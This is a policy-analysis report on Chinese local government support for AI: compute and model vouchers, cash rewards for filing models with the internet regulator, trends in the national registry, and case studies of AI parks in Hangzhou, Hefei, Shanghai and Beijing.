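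Beijing has changed which companies qualify for its computing vouchers. The start-up would have got back 2 million yuan in 2024 but nothing in 2025, because the Beijing Municipal Bureau of Economy and Information Technology's *算力券补贴申报说明* (2025) required at least 80 million yuan of computing for a project to develop a large model, and 20 million for one to build a general-purpose agent. The bureau's 2026 terms, in *算力券政策申报说明* (2026), make some smaller companies eligible again. A company that publishes its project as open source can recover 20% of its computing bill, up to 1 million yuan, and one with a newly registered model can recover 10%, up to 300,000. A company working on one of the city's industrial AI priorities needs a contract of at least 20 million yuan. Only a special category of research institute can recover half its bill, up to 30 million.

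Which city is most generous therefore depends on the size of the bill. A company with a 150 million yuan bill would have recovered 30 million from Beijing under the 2025 terms and 10 million from Shenzhen. With a 10 million yuan bill, it would have recovered far more from Shenzhen.

A company can sometimes claim from more than one government. Beijing allows this if national, city and district money together cover no more than half of a contract. Shenzhen's rule is less clear. Under the bureau's checklist for reviewers, *2026年度深圳市训力券形式审查要点*, a project can have other public support for its computing if that support does not exceed 50% of the contract. Shenzhen's Longgang district separately offers up to 30% of a computing bill, capped at 6 million yuan, under *深圳市龙岗区关于支持人工智能产业引领高质量发展若干措施*. Read literally, the city's rule would let a Longgang company recover 80%, though officials may apply the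 limit to the two subsidies combined.

Several localities favour Chinese chips, and Hangzhou and Wenzhou do so through their rates. Beijing's 2026 terms include no such bonus, but they exclude equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. Beijing has instead helped the companies that buy the chips. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips* describes a draft plan to subsidise purchases of Chinese processors for computing services. Under Beijing E-Town's *经开区2025年国产算力底座专项奖励办事指南*, the zone pays cloud companies up to 10% of the price of servers with Chinese AI chips, capped at 10 million yuan.

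### Hangzhou's missing zero

In June 2025 Hangzhou announced a four-year compute voucher programme, but published figures for its budget differ. The Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou unveils 20 new AI policies to build national innovation hub* (2025) put it at 10 billion yuan, while Xinhua's *Hangzhou unveils plan to build AI innovation hub* (2025) and a local news portal's *Hangzhou rolls out 20 new policies to build artificial intelligence hub* (2025) put it at 1 billion yuan.

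The smaller figure is almost certainly right. The city's measures, *支持人工智能全产业链高质量发展的若干措施* (2024), set the budget at 250 million yuan a year and remain in force until the end of 2027, which gives a four-year total of 1 billion yuan. The larger figure was probably a translation error, since large sums in Chinese are expressed in units of 100 million, and ten of those units make 1 billion.

All three reports from 2025 also give a subsidy rate of up to 60%, twice the highest rate in the 2024 measures. Two of them describe it as a combined rate, which suggests it includes money from the districts. If so, the start-up in the table could recover up to 6 million yuan in Hangzhou.

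In June 2026 Hangzhou announced more funding for "one-person companies", whose founders use AI to do the work of a staff. According to the city government's *Hangzhou launches three-year AI entrepreneurship plan* (2026), a qualifying company can receive up to 10 million yuan a year for computing, and the city will issue 1 billion yuan of AI service vouchers by 2028. The plan also aims to attract 5,000 high-growth start-ups, which would each receive 200,000 yuan over the whole period if they shared the vouchers equally.

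### Paying for the use of models

Model vouchers became common in 2024. They help a hospital, factory or software company use AI without training its own model. Most cover both access to a model over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and a copy of the model that the customer runs on its own machines. Developers usually charge for API access by the amount of text processed.

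Under Beijing's *模型券奖励政策申报说明* (2024), the city paid up to 50% of the first 1 million yuan of a company's API fees, 25% of the next 4 million and 10% of anything above that. A company with 10 million yuan of fees could recover 2 million. Rates were lower, starting at 20%, for models run on the customer's own machines.

| Locality and year of terms | Budget for model use (million yuan) | Limit per company or contract (million yuan) | Refund on 1 million yuan of API fees (million yuan) | Refund on 10 million yuan of API fees (million yuan) |
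|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai, 2025 | 300 | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| City of Beijing, 2024 | Not stated | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Beijing E-Town, 2026 | 100 a year | 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Zhuhai, 2025 (draft) | Up to 300 in total | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |

The E-Town terms come from the zone's *2026年上半年人工智能“模型券”办事指南* (2026). Like the city of Beijing, E-Town pays only for models that have passed the national filing process.

In July 2026 E-Town opened a website that removes most of the paperwork. When companies buy access to models there, the system checks their records and deducts the subsidy from the price. E-Town advertises subsidies of up to 65%, on top of a discount for collective purchasing, and plans to speed up its compute vouchers too (Beijing E-Town, 2026). The 65% applies to models, so it is not comparable with the 30% that E-Town pays towards computing. Faster payment may matter more to a small company than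 the higher rate.

Shanghai now also calls its model vouchers "token vouchers", after the short pieces of text that developers count to measure use. Companies report the number of tokens they have used on the city's 2026 forms, where the sample entries list commercial models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and SenseTime. Some of the subsidy for a local hospital or advertising agency therefore goes to an AI developer. If that developer is in another city, such as Hangzhou, Shanghai is helping to fund that city's AI industry.

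Data vouchers are smaller. Shanghai set aside 100 million yuan for them and pays up to 30% of a purchase, with a limit of 5 million yuan. The Shenzhen Government Services and Data Management Bureau's *2026年深圳市人工智能语料券专项资金申报指南* offers the same rate with a limit of 2 million yuan. Shenzhen also pays companies up to 400,000 yuan for making large datasets public, which can help developers anywhere in the country.

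### Six districts and one AI agent

Within about a week in March 2026, six districts published draft measures to support OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that browses the web and processes files on instructions in ordinary language. OpenClaw has no AI model of its own and connects existing ones to messaging apps, so each task uses tokens from some developer's model.

Shenzhen's Longgang district acted first, announcing ten measures on 7 March. They included a voucher for "digital employees" worth up to 2 million yuan a year per company, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese local governments roll out subsidies to attract OpenClaw AI developers*. The high-tech zone in Wuxi, near Shanghai, followed on 9 March with twelve measures, including up to 300,000 yuan a year for one-person companies that use local computing and up to 5 million yuan for technical breakthroughs.

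*China's OpenClaw push* (Cheng, 2026) also describes offers from Changshu, Hefei's high-tech zone, Xiaoshan in Hangzhou and Qixia in Nanjing. Hefei's offer was the broadest, with up to 10 million yuan across computing, data, investment and help in finding customers. Longgang offered up to the same amount in investment alone. The article's summary mentions commitments of up to 20 million yuan per recipient, but no offer it describes exceeds 10 million.

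The packages were nearly identical, but Wuxi was probably working on its own before Longgang published, because two days is very little time to write twelve measures. CnTechPost connects both drafts to the central government's annual work report, which had just mentioned AI agents for the first time. The districts may both have been responding to that report, with competition mostly affecting how quickly they published and how much they offered. Neither Shanghai nor the city of Beijing joined in, which fits the promotion theory, as it is better supported for lower levels of government.

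The national vulnerability database warned that a badly configured OpenClaw could expose its users to attack. Cheng thinks the districts, which once counted companies and employees, are starting to compete over how many agents they host and how much computing those agents use. This would be a poor measure of success, because an agent can use many tokens without doing anything useful.

### Budgets are not payments

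Every rate in these documents is a maximum. Shenzhen limits the number of vouchers to what its annual research budget allows. Shenzhen Daily's *City unveils new incentives to lead in AI industry* (2024) reports that the city set aside up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training models. Fifty companies claiming 10 million yuan each would use all of it. In Shanghai, 200 companies each recovering 3 million yuan would use up the 600 million yuan for computing.

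The documents also don't give the amount that any city has paid. Shenzhen and E-Town publish notices of successful applicants before they transfer the money, so a researcher might be able to add up the awards. Without such a count, a budget of 600 million yuan shows only the upper limit on spending. Actual spending could be very low if other cities have had the same trouble as the one where nobody took up the vouchers.

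Press reports of budgets are not much help. *Every year, Shanghai allocates 1 billion RMB worth of computing power vouchers* (2026) is a short news item about an investment conference. Its figure exactly matches the total for compute, model and data vouchers in the city's 2025 measures, but the measures do not describe the money as annual. Xinhua's *China's tech hub Shenzhen to launch 10 bln yuan fund* (2025) reported that Shenzhen would raise 4.5 billion yuan that year to support AI, and that the money would cover up to 60% of companies' computing costs. The 4.5 billion yuan is nine times the city's yearly budget for developing and training models, so most of it was presumably for other things.

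A full list of payments would not show what the vouchers achieved, because some companies would have rented the same computing anyway. Suppliers can also take part of the subsidy by raising prices. If a supplier raises the price of a 10 million yuan contract to 12 million, a customer with a 50% voucher pays 6 million instead of 5 million, and the supplier receives an extra 2 million. Beijing requires prices in line with the market, but vouchers can raise the market price when chips are scarce. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research quoted by OODA Loop, expected vouchers to help with cost but not with the scarcity of processors.

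It is also unclear how often vouchers make companies move. Wang and colleagues found a software company from Jiangsu that set up a joint venture in Shanghai partly because of the city's computing subsidies. But the deputy general manager of a chip-design software company that moved its headquarters from Suzhou to Shanghai cited the city's industry and its support for trying out new products, and said companies needed those more than computing subsidies. One official worried that some companies open a branch only to collect the money. Such branches do little for the city that pays for them and nothing for China as a whole.

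### Too small for frontier training

The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that vouchers can support smaller, specialised models and start-ups' running costs, but not training large general-purpose models. The budgets support this conclusion. Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Beijing E-Town together set aside about 1.45 billion yuan for computing, assuming that Shanghai's money covers a single year and Shenzhen spends all of its money on vouchers.

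In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about 127 billion a year. Tencent reported capital spending of about 77 billion yuan for 2024. ByteDance is privately owned and does not publish comparable accounts. The four voucher budgets total about 0.7% of Alibaba and Tencent's combined yearly figure. The company figures are not the latest and include equipment unrelated to AI training, but even if only a tenth of the money went to training, it would be about fourteen times the four budgets.

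The limits per company matter just as much. Shenzhen's 10 million yuan maximum equals about 40 minutes of Alibaba's planned spending. Vouchers could help an independent developer that rents its computing more. Beijing's 2025 terms would have returned 20% of a 150 million yuan bill, enough to pay for a longer training run or several more experiments. Hangzhou can also relax its 8 million yuan limit for companies that build general-purpose models handling text, images and other kinds of data.

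Cities have other ways to support research on a larger scale. The measures that created Shanghai's vouchers also allow the city to give a single new AI research institute up to 500 million yuan over three to five years, almost as much as it set aside for all its compute vouchers.

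## Cash rewards for filing AI models: what the registry shows

Before a Chinese company can open a chatbot to the public, the internet regulator (the CAC) must review it and add it to a public list, a process called filing. Many cities and districts pay companies a cash reward for completing it. Officials also cite the number of local entries as a sign of success, so they have a reason to want more. The list is one of the few nationwide records of who offers AI services in China and where, so it matters whether the rewards have inflated it.

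### From application to filing number

Generative AI services must be filed if they could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes most public chatbots and image generators. Tools that a company keeps for its own staff are exempt.

The Guangzhou government explains the steps for filing a model in *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies. The developer first gets a form from the provincial office of the internet regulator. It then tests its own model and prepares a security assessment report, a description of the training data, the rules its staff followed to label it, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also provides two kinds of test account, one with the service's additional content filters and one without, so that reviewers can see how the model behaves on its own.

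Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If they are not satisfied, the developer revises the documents or the model and resubmits. Once the officials are satisfied, they send the application to the CAC in Beijing, which does its own review and issues a filing number. A developer that fails at this stage has to start again. The process usually takes two to five months, according to *China's AI Landscape*, a study of the registry that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab wrote for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

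A lighter procedure, called registration, applies to services that run on someone else's filed model, such as a travel company's assistant that sends questions to Alibaba's model. It does not require a security assessment report. According to the Guangzhou guide, registrations also go to Beijing for a second review, but according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the CAC's local offices handle them. Both filed and registered services must display the name and number of the model they use.

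Companies also have to file certain algorithms separately. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, traces this duty to the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the January 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which means generating text, voices, images or video. A company with one filed model may therefore have several filed algorithms.

### What localities pay

Chongqing gives a company 500,000 yuan the first time it completes a filing, under the city's software industry measures of December 2025. Guangzhou's Haizhu district pays up to 1 million yuan for filing a model, according to the text of its June 2024 rules published by Laoyaoba, a semiconductor news site. The district also pays up to 200,000 yuan for filing an algorithm, but a company that files both gets only the larger reward.

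A filing in Haizhu can be worth more than the reward. It qualifies a company for a subsidy of up to 1.5 million yuan a year towards improving and running its models, although companies with annual revenue of 20 million yuan qualify without a filing. A company with a filing that sets up a subsidiary in the district can also recover up to 60% of the subsidiary's rent, capped at 800,000 yuan a year. The city of Guangzhou pays half of the reward and these subsidies, so a reward of 1 million yuan costs Haizhu only 500,000. This gives the district a reason to be more generous than it would be if it paid the full amount.

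Other localities reward filing through their voucher programs. Under Zhuhai's draft measures, filing a model could add 1 million yuan in voucher support on a 10 million yuan computing bill, twice Chongqing's reward. In Beijing, filing makes a developer's customers eligible for model vouchers.

The largest reported reward is in Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, which raised it from 2 million yuan in 2023 to 5 million in 2025, according to Qian's article. A Xuhui government tender from autumn 2025, *徐汇区大模型备案、登记咨询及算法安全测评服务*, confirms that the district wants companies to file but does not mention a cash reward. The district offered a contractor up to 1.25 million yuan to hold at least 40 coaching sessions on filing and 20 on registration for local companies by August 2026, so that every company that should file does so. Bidders could earn extra points for staff who had coached companies through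 filing before, so filing had evidently created some business for consultants.

Qian reports that dozens of cities in the five leading provinces pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan for a filing. She also mentions a Hangzhou offer of 50 million yuan for foundation models, which may be a different kind of subsidy. A draft policy from Hangzhou's Shangcheng district, *上城区打造人工智能先导区若干政策措施*, offers up to 50 million yuan towards the cost of training a nationally leading general-purpose model. The draft's filing reward is up to 500,000 yuan, depending on the company's spending on testing and similar items.

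A company cannot profit from a filing if the district only refunds its expenses. Chongqing instead pays a flat 500,000 yuan, so any company that can prepare an application for less makes a profit. But both Chongqing and Haizhu limit the reward to a company's first filing, so a company cannot collect it repeatedly by filing similar chatbots. Xuhui is less strict with blockchain services. Its September 2025 measures, published on the Shanghai government's website, pay 100,000 yuan per filing, up to 500,000 yuan a year.

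### Why pay companies to obey the law?

Since filing is compulsory, these rewards pay companies for something they already have to do. Cheng and Lim (2025) offer an explanation in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*. They argue that Beijing sets the goals for AI but depends on private companies to reach them, and that orders alone have limited effect on companies in such a fast-moving industry. On this view, local governments use subsidies, tax relief, cheap land and investment partly as a means of regulation, to encourage companies to follow central aims.

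Local governments can also attract companies by regulating them lightly. Cheng and Lim describe how Wuhan allowed Baidu to run fully driverless taxis in 2022, before China had national legislation on accident liability. Baidu had more than 400 of the taxis there by 2024, when one of them hit a pedestrian. A district cannot relax the filing rules in the same way, because the CAC makes the final decision, but it can pay companies to apply and help them prepare. This brings more services under the CAC's supervision and gives the district more filings to report.

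Cheng and Lim draw on company charters, contracts, policy documents and case studies, and do not try to measure results. Their evidence shows that localities offer money for following central aims, but it cannot show how many companies would have followed those aims without the money. They attribute the generosity of these rewards partly to how the Party evaluates local officials, an explanation that fits districts better than provinces.

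### Who files, and where

Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from the registry, up to November 2025, combining two datasets. She used the one on generative AI services to see who was developing models and who was using existing ones, and the one on deep-synthesis algorithms to see what the leading developers were building. The CAC had listed only 1,183 filed and registered services by the end of 2025, so most of the 6,000 records must be algorithms, and the total is not a count of Chinese AI models.

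Private companies have dominated the development and use of AI models since 2023. State-owned firms have become more active but have few models: China Mobile had three, China Telecom five and the computer maker Inspur seven. Universities and government bodies mostly built specialised models, such as one for civil engineering at Tongji University and one for Chinese and South-East Asian law in Guangxi. Public hospitals had put five AI medical assistants into service, and state-controlled banks had seven customer-service assistants.

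Private ownership does not make these companies independent of the state. Cheng and Lim cite a study that found only five of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal ties to the Party or government. But the state would still have to bring together many separately owned companies to create a unified AGI effort, and the registry gives some idea of how many.

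Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80% of model development and use, and the top three for over 60%. Qian attributes this concentration to money and talent as well as subsidies, since richer local governments can pay larger rewards.

The registry is a poor guide to technical progress. It normally has one entry per family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one, and a company can release a much better model without adding to the count. A laboratory with one entry may therefore matter far more than a software company with five. The registry also leaves out military systems, any secret state projects, companies' internal tools and services offered only abroad. The review delays entries until some months after the developer has finished the work.

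### How fast the list is growing

At the end of 2025, the list contained 748 filed and 435 registered services, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC has updated it every two months since. The table combines the CAC's latest notice with earlier notices reported by Digital Policy Alert in *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and by the business news outlet Yicai in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

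| Period | New filings | New registrations | Total filed | Total registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

Companies completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, up from 37 a month in 2025. Registrations grew faster, from about 28 a month to 52.

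The growth within 2026 is harder to interpret because local offices announce entries in batches, so a busy two months may partly reflect when officials finished their paperwork. Beijing added 106 registrations at once on 19 November, bringing its total to 352, according to Jiemian's *北京市新增106款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Five days later Guangdong announced 36 filings, as Yicai reported in *广东省新增36款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026).

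Officials use these numbers to advertise their cities. In January, the Beijing government published *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial Application Scale* (2026), which put the city's filed models at over 200, or 30% of the national total. The government also claimed 35% of filings and registrations combined. That share is too high for the national totals at the end of 2025, when Beijing's 147 registrations were about 34% of the country's, so the city may have used an older total. China Daily reported that a deputy director of Shanghai's economy commission cited the city's 149 filings as of February alongside the revenue of its AI companies.

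### Testing for padding

A reward can raise a city's count without raising the national one, as when a company that might have filed in Suzhou moves to Shanghai for the money. The national count rises only if the reward leads a company to file when it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose that preparing an application costs 300,000 yuan and the local reward is 500,000. A company that expects to earn 2 million yuan from its chatbot would file even without the reward. A company that expects to earn only 100,000 would lose 200,000 by filing without the reward but make 300,000 with it, so the reward adds its filing to the national list.

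Qian suspects that some entries were filed mainly for the rewards, but she does not test this. A proper test would compare districts that introduced a reward with similar districts that did not, and look for a rise in first-time filings two to five months later. Since the rewards go to first filings, it should also look for companies that file once through a newly created subsidiary. Services that have almost no users, or that close soon after the developer collects the reward, would also suggest that the money motivated the filing. The CAC's list could supply the filing data, but not the number of users.

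The national figures are a weaker test of whether rewards explain the growth. Chongqing and Haizhu pay for filing a model, not for registering a service built on someone else's. If rewards were the main reason for the growth, filings should have grown faster than registrations, but registrations grew faster. This suggests that something besides the rewards has been driving much of the growth. It doesn't rule out padding among the filings, because registration is easier and a growing choice of good models makes it more attractive.

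One likely cause is demand. China now has more than 700 million users of generative AI, according to *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026), an EFE report in ABC Color. *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (MLex, 2026) reports that founders set up 55,000 generative AI companies in those six months, 28% more than a year earlier. Companies completed only 240 filings in the same period. Most of the new companies probably had no service that needed filing, but the rewards clearly did not lead a large share of them to file.

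A successful model can also prompt more filings. Qian found that new models surged about six months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and that new services using existing models surged after about three months. Allowing for review times, this timing fits a rush to compete with DeepSeek or build on its model.

Enforcement gives companies another reason to file. By July 2026 the CAC had dealt with more than 14,000 rule-breaking AI products in the first phase of a campaign, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The regulator has also begun listing new kinds of service, though these account for little of the growth so far. Yicai reported that seven of the filings in July and August were for AI that runs on phones. The next two months added three more phone-based services and one designed to simulate human companionship.

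### Why rich provinces lead

The filed models are concentrated in five provinces, and the AI industry itself looks concentrated in much the same places. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, estimates that five provinces accounted for over 80% of the industry by size in 2025, according to the trade bulletin *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Its list matches Qian's except that it has Shandong instead of Jiangsu. Eastern China also accounted for 90.7% of the revenue of larger internet companies in the first five months of 2026, according to the official bulletin *2026年1—5月份互联网和相关服务业运行情况* (2026). Most models would probably be filed in the same places even without rewards.

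The match does not prove that rewards have no effect. Subsidies may have helped concentrate the industry in the first place, and rich provinces have both more companies and more money for rewards, so the two influences are hard to separate. Beijing's share of national filings fell from 30% in January to about 26% by 28 October 2026. The city had 325 filed services by then, according to Qianlong's *北京新增6款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). Other places may be catching up because of their rewards or because the AI business is spreading.

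Xuhui led in filings before its reward reached the present level. In October 2023, the *Xinmin Evening News* reported that three of the first eight organisations to complete a filing were in the district: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, SenseTime and MiniMax (Sun Yun, 2023). All three existed before 2023. The head of Infinigence AI, a Xuhui start-up that grew from seven employees to more than 200 in two years, gave more credit to nearby computing power, suppliers and engineers than to individual subsidies, according to Fan, in *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*. The head of a company in a government-backed cluster has some reason to praise it, but this account agrees with what the chip-design manager who moved to Shanghai said about computing subsidies.

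Qian thinks the rewards are large enough to influence where companies operate, and compares them with the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, which she puts at under $300,000. This comparison overstates how much the rewards matter to leading developers. DeepSeek's published figure of $294,000 covers only the computing for the last stage of training, in which it taught an existing model, V3, to reason. DeepSeek had estimated the cost of training V3 at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Qian cautions that the R1 figure leaves out computing, but it covers computing and leaves out the base model. Xuhui's reward of 5 million yuan, or about $715,000, would cover around 12% of the two stages together. Her other example, the $535,000 that MiniMax spent on computing for its M1 model, also excludes the cost of the model M1 was built on.

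The rewards matter more to a small company that adapts a free model, because its whole project may cost less than the reward. Padding is also most likely among such companies. It would waste some public money and reviewers' time, but very little of the computing that frontier laboratories need. Even if every company that completed a filing in the first ten months of 2026 had received 1 million yuan, the total would have been about 500 million yuan, roughly a third of the combined computing voucher budgets of Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Beijing E-Town.

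## AI parks and government investment funds: case studies

Vouchers and filing rewards mostly help companies with their running costs. Localities also build parks and buy shares in companies to attract and keep them. An AI park is a group of offices and laboratories, sometimes with housing, that a local government or its developer builds for AI companies. A guidance fund is a government-sponsored investment fund that buys stakes in companies in favoured industries. Both tie up money much longer than vouchers do, so mistakes cost more.

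### What a park offers and what it wants back

Shanghai's Pudong New Area opened Zhangjiang AI Innovation Town in September 2025. According to the Shanghai government's *AI innovation hub unveiled in Zhangjiang* (2025), offices rent for as little as 1 yuan per square metre per day, newcomers get free short-term accommodation, and young professionals can apply for subsidised flats for up to three years. Vouchers cover up to the full cost of computing, AI models and data, with a limit of 1 million yuan for each. At the lowest rate, a start-up with 500 square metres would pay about 180,000 yuan a year in rent and could receive up to 3 million yuan in vouchers.

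Parks have also long attracted companies with cheap land and partial tax refunds. In their report for the American research institute RAND, DiPippo and colleagues find that tight budgets and central government restrictions have left less room for such deals.

Some local governments try to become a start-up's first customer instead. Hangzhou's Yuhang district publishes a list of what its government needs and another of what local companies can offer. *未来之城锻造解锁未来之钥* (Tang and Liang, 2026), a promotional page for the *Zhejiang Daily*, reports 41 government needs and 90 company offers, more than 30 of which had led to pilots or other uses in the district. Unlike a rent discount, a working government project gives a young company something to show its next customer.

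In return, the host expects tax revenue, jobs and figures to report. Zhangjiang's original targets for 2027 were more than 500 companies, 100 registered large models and three to five globally competitive firms.

### Hangzhou: a town beside Alibaba

Hangzhou's AI Town is one of Zhejiang province's "featured towns", most of which are special development zones rather than ordinary towns. It opened in 2017 in Yuhang, inside a larger zone called Future Sci-Tech City. The Hangzhou government's *China (Hangzhou) Artificial Intelligence Town* (2020) describes a three-year plan for more than ten research institutes, 30 incubators and support for 1,000 projects. In the first half of 2020 the town attracted 2.2 billion yuan of investment, more than any other featured town in the province, according to the Hangzhou government's *Featured towns receive high investment* (2020).

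The latest results cover wider areas. Tang and Liang report that Yuhang had 180 larger AI companies at the end of 2025, with revenue of more than 118 billion yuan, and was aiming for 150 billion in 2026. Another promotional page published five months earlier, Tang, Liang and Chen's *未来之城 攀高奋进* (2026), put the district's AI industry at more than 150 billion yuan already, presumably under a broader definition. Hangzhou's AI industry as a whole took in 211.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 23.4% on a year earlier, according to the city government's *Hangzhou's AI industry gains momentum* (2026).

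It is hard to tell how much of this the town caused. Alibaba, the largest AI company in the zone, started in Hangzhou in 1999, eighteen years before the town opened. The town has probably benefited more from Alibaba than the reverse. The zone's officials seem to recognise this, since the zone opened its newest AI park jointly with Alibaba in September 2025. That park has about 65,000 square metres of space and had attracted 70 projects by January.

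Future Sci-Tech City also advertises a 67.56% success rate for the start-ups it recruited through its talent programme, meaning that 706 of the 1,045 projects signed between 2013 and 2025 still exist. But the projects signed in 2025 have had little time to fail, and a company can survive for years on grants. One brain–computer interface company, for example, won support of up to 10 million yuan over five years.

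Other districts of Hangzhou have done the same. Xiaoshan's Turing Town also dates from 2017, and in 2023 it turned to generative AI in partnership with the equipment maker H3C, according to Huanqiu's *图灵小镇的“热带雨林”式创新生态*. Linping's Computing Power Town opened in 2021 and has a claimed total of more than 2,600 chip and AI companies, according to Huanqiu's *2025长三角人工智能产业融合共生发展大会在杭举办* (2025). Gongshu is also building an AI hub and aims to go from 56 large AI firms to 150 by 2030, according to the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou boosts future industries with AI-led transformation* (2025). Hangzhou has so many AI companies that all of these places may fill up, but building four of them would be much riskier for a city without a company like Alibaba.

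### Hefei: a specialist in speech

Hefei, the capital of inland Anhui province, focused on speech technology. In an essay for the British innovation foundation Nesta, Jeffrey Ding traces the city's China Speech Valley to a 2012 agreement between the province and the industry ministry (MIIT) to set up the first national-level AI industrial area. After the national AI plan of 2017, the province and city aimed to spend 3.2 billion yuan on speech technology by 2020.

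By January 2019 Speech Valley had more than 300 companies. If the governments spent the full amount, they spent about 10 million yuan per company. The most important tenant was iFlytek, the central government's chosen champion for speech, which built an open platform so that other developers could add speech recognition to their products. The University of Science and Technology of China, also in Hefei, supplied research and graduates.

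Ding nevertheless had doubts about the cluster. Hefei produced only 20 AI start-ups between 2013 and November 2018, about 2% of Beijing's total, so most of the 300 tenants must have been older companies, branches of outside firms, or businesses that the start-up count did not class as AI. He also thought the city might need a wider range of AI skills. That concern looks more justified now that general-purpose models handle speech as one function among many. Hefei's broad OpenClaw offer in March 2026 suggests that the city has since widened its range.

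### Zhangjiang: targets ahead of tenants

Zhangjiang's AI town opened with twenty companies and is too new to judge by results. It covers 2 square kilometres, with 700,000 square metres of industrial space, and Pudong wants it to have 1,000 new AI companies and an industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Shanghai aims to cluster 1,000 AI firms* (2025).

Four months later, Pudong raised the 2027 target from 500 companies to more than 800, according to the Shanghai government's *Pudong promotes Zhangjiang AI Innovation Town development* (2026). Going from 20 to 800 by the end of 2027 would take about 29 new companies a month. The first target was to "attract" companies, but the second is to "cluster" them, wording that allows Pudong to count companies already in the area, which would make the goal easier to reach.

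Shanghai already had other AI parks. The Shanghai government's *West Bund AI Valley* (2024) describes one with 1.2 million square metres of buildings and the same goal of a 100 billion yuan industry. The government's *Maqiao AI Zone* (2024) describes another, which overlaps less because it concentrates on robots. Empty space is a problem even in Shanghai, where the Science and Technology Commission's report for 2025 lists measures to fill unsold or unlet buildings in industrial and science parks.

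### Mentougou: nearly three years late and much smaller

In January 2018 Mentougou, a district in Beijing's western suburbs, announced an AI park that would take five years and an estimated 13.8 billion yuan to build. It was to house about 400 companies with an annual output of about 50 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *Beijing to build technology park for developing artificial intelligence* (2018). The developer was a subsidiary of the Zhongguancun Development Group (ZGC Group), a Beijing state-owned company.

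In February 2025, construction began on the main area of what appears to be the same project. By then the district expected just over 200 companies and 10 billion yuan of output, according to the Beijing government's *Construction of an AI Tech Park in Western Beijing Underway* (2025), so the expected number of companies had halved and the expected output had fallen by 80%.

The first phase opened that October with 170,000 of a planned 800,000 square metres. *Zhongguancun (West Beijing) Artificial Intelligence Sci-Tech Park has officially opened* (2025), from the developer, ZGC Group, mentions just over ten companies in the first group of tenants. If each took a generous 1,000 square metres, they would fill about 6% of the first phase, though more companies may have moved in since opening day. The park also has a computing centre with 700 petaflops of Chinese-made capacity, according to the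 Beijing government's *ZGC (Jingxi) AI Technology Park Opens* (2025).

Mentougou faces plenty of competition from nearby AI parks. In March 2025 Chaoyang, a richer Beijing district, unveiled a park for industrial AI with a planned area of 520,000 square metres, according to the Beijing government's *China's First Industrial AI Industrial Park Unveiled* (2025). Xiong'an, the new city that the central government is building south of Beijing, also has an AI park. Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Building the 'City of the Future'* that it attracted more than 60 companies in its first eight months. Mentougou's plan names seven priority industries, from manufacturing to tourism, a range so broad that it gives companies little reason to choose Mentougou over the others.

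Some industrial parks fail completely. The local government of Leiyang, a small city in Hunan, promised a 10 billion yuan industrial park for baby strollers. Caixin's commentary *Local Phantom Industrial Parks Expose the Perils of Manufactured Growth* (2026) calls the result a "hollowed-out vanity project".

The table compares the four AI parks. Hangzhou's output figure is an actual result, but it covers all of Yuhang District, not only the park. The other output figures are targets.

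| Park | Start | Money | Companies | Annual output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou AI Town | 2017 | 2.2 billion yuan of investment attracted in the first half of 2020 | 180 larger AI firms in the district, end of 2025 | Over 118 billion yuan in the district, 2025 |
| China Speech Valley, Hefei | 2012 | 3.2 billion yuan of planned spending by 2020 | Over 300, January 2019 | Not stated |
| Zhangjiang AI Innovation Town | 2025 | No total stated | 20 at opening; target of over 800 by 2027 | Target of 100 billion yuan by 2030 |
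| Mentougou AI park | Planned 2018, opened 2025 | 13.8 billion yuan estimated in 2018 | Just over 10 at opening; target of over 200 | Target of 10 billion yuan, down from 50 billion |

### How a guidance fund invests

Mentougou and ZGC Group also set up a 1 billion yuan AI fund, so the park's developer can own stakes in its tenants. This is a small example of a guidance fund, in which a government puts in the first money and names the industries it wants to support. Professional managers run the fund, often raise more money from private investors, and choose the companies. They hope to sell the stakes later at a profit, for example when a company lists on a stock exchange.

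DiPippo and colleagues report that the number of government investment funds grew from fewer than 100 in 2014 to more than 2,100 in 2024. By 2025 governments and other investors had committed more than 13 trillion yuan to them, and the funds had invested about half of it. The 100 billion yuan AI industry fund that Hangzhou planned in 2025 would put about 50 billion yuan into companies if it invested the same share.

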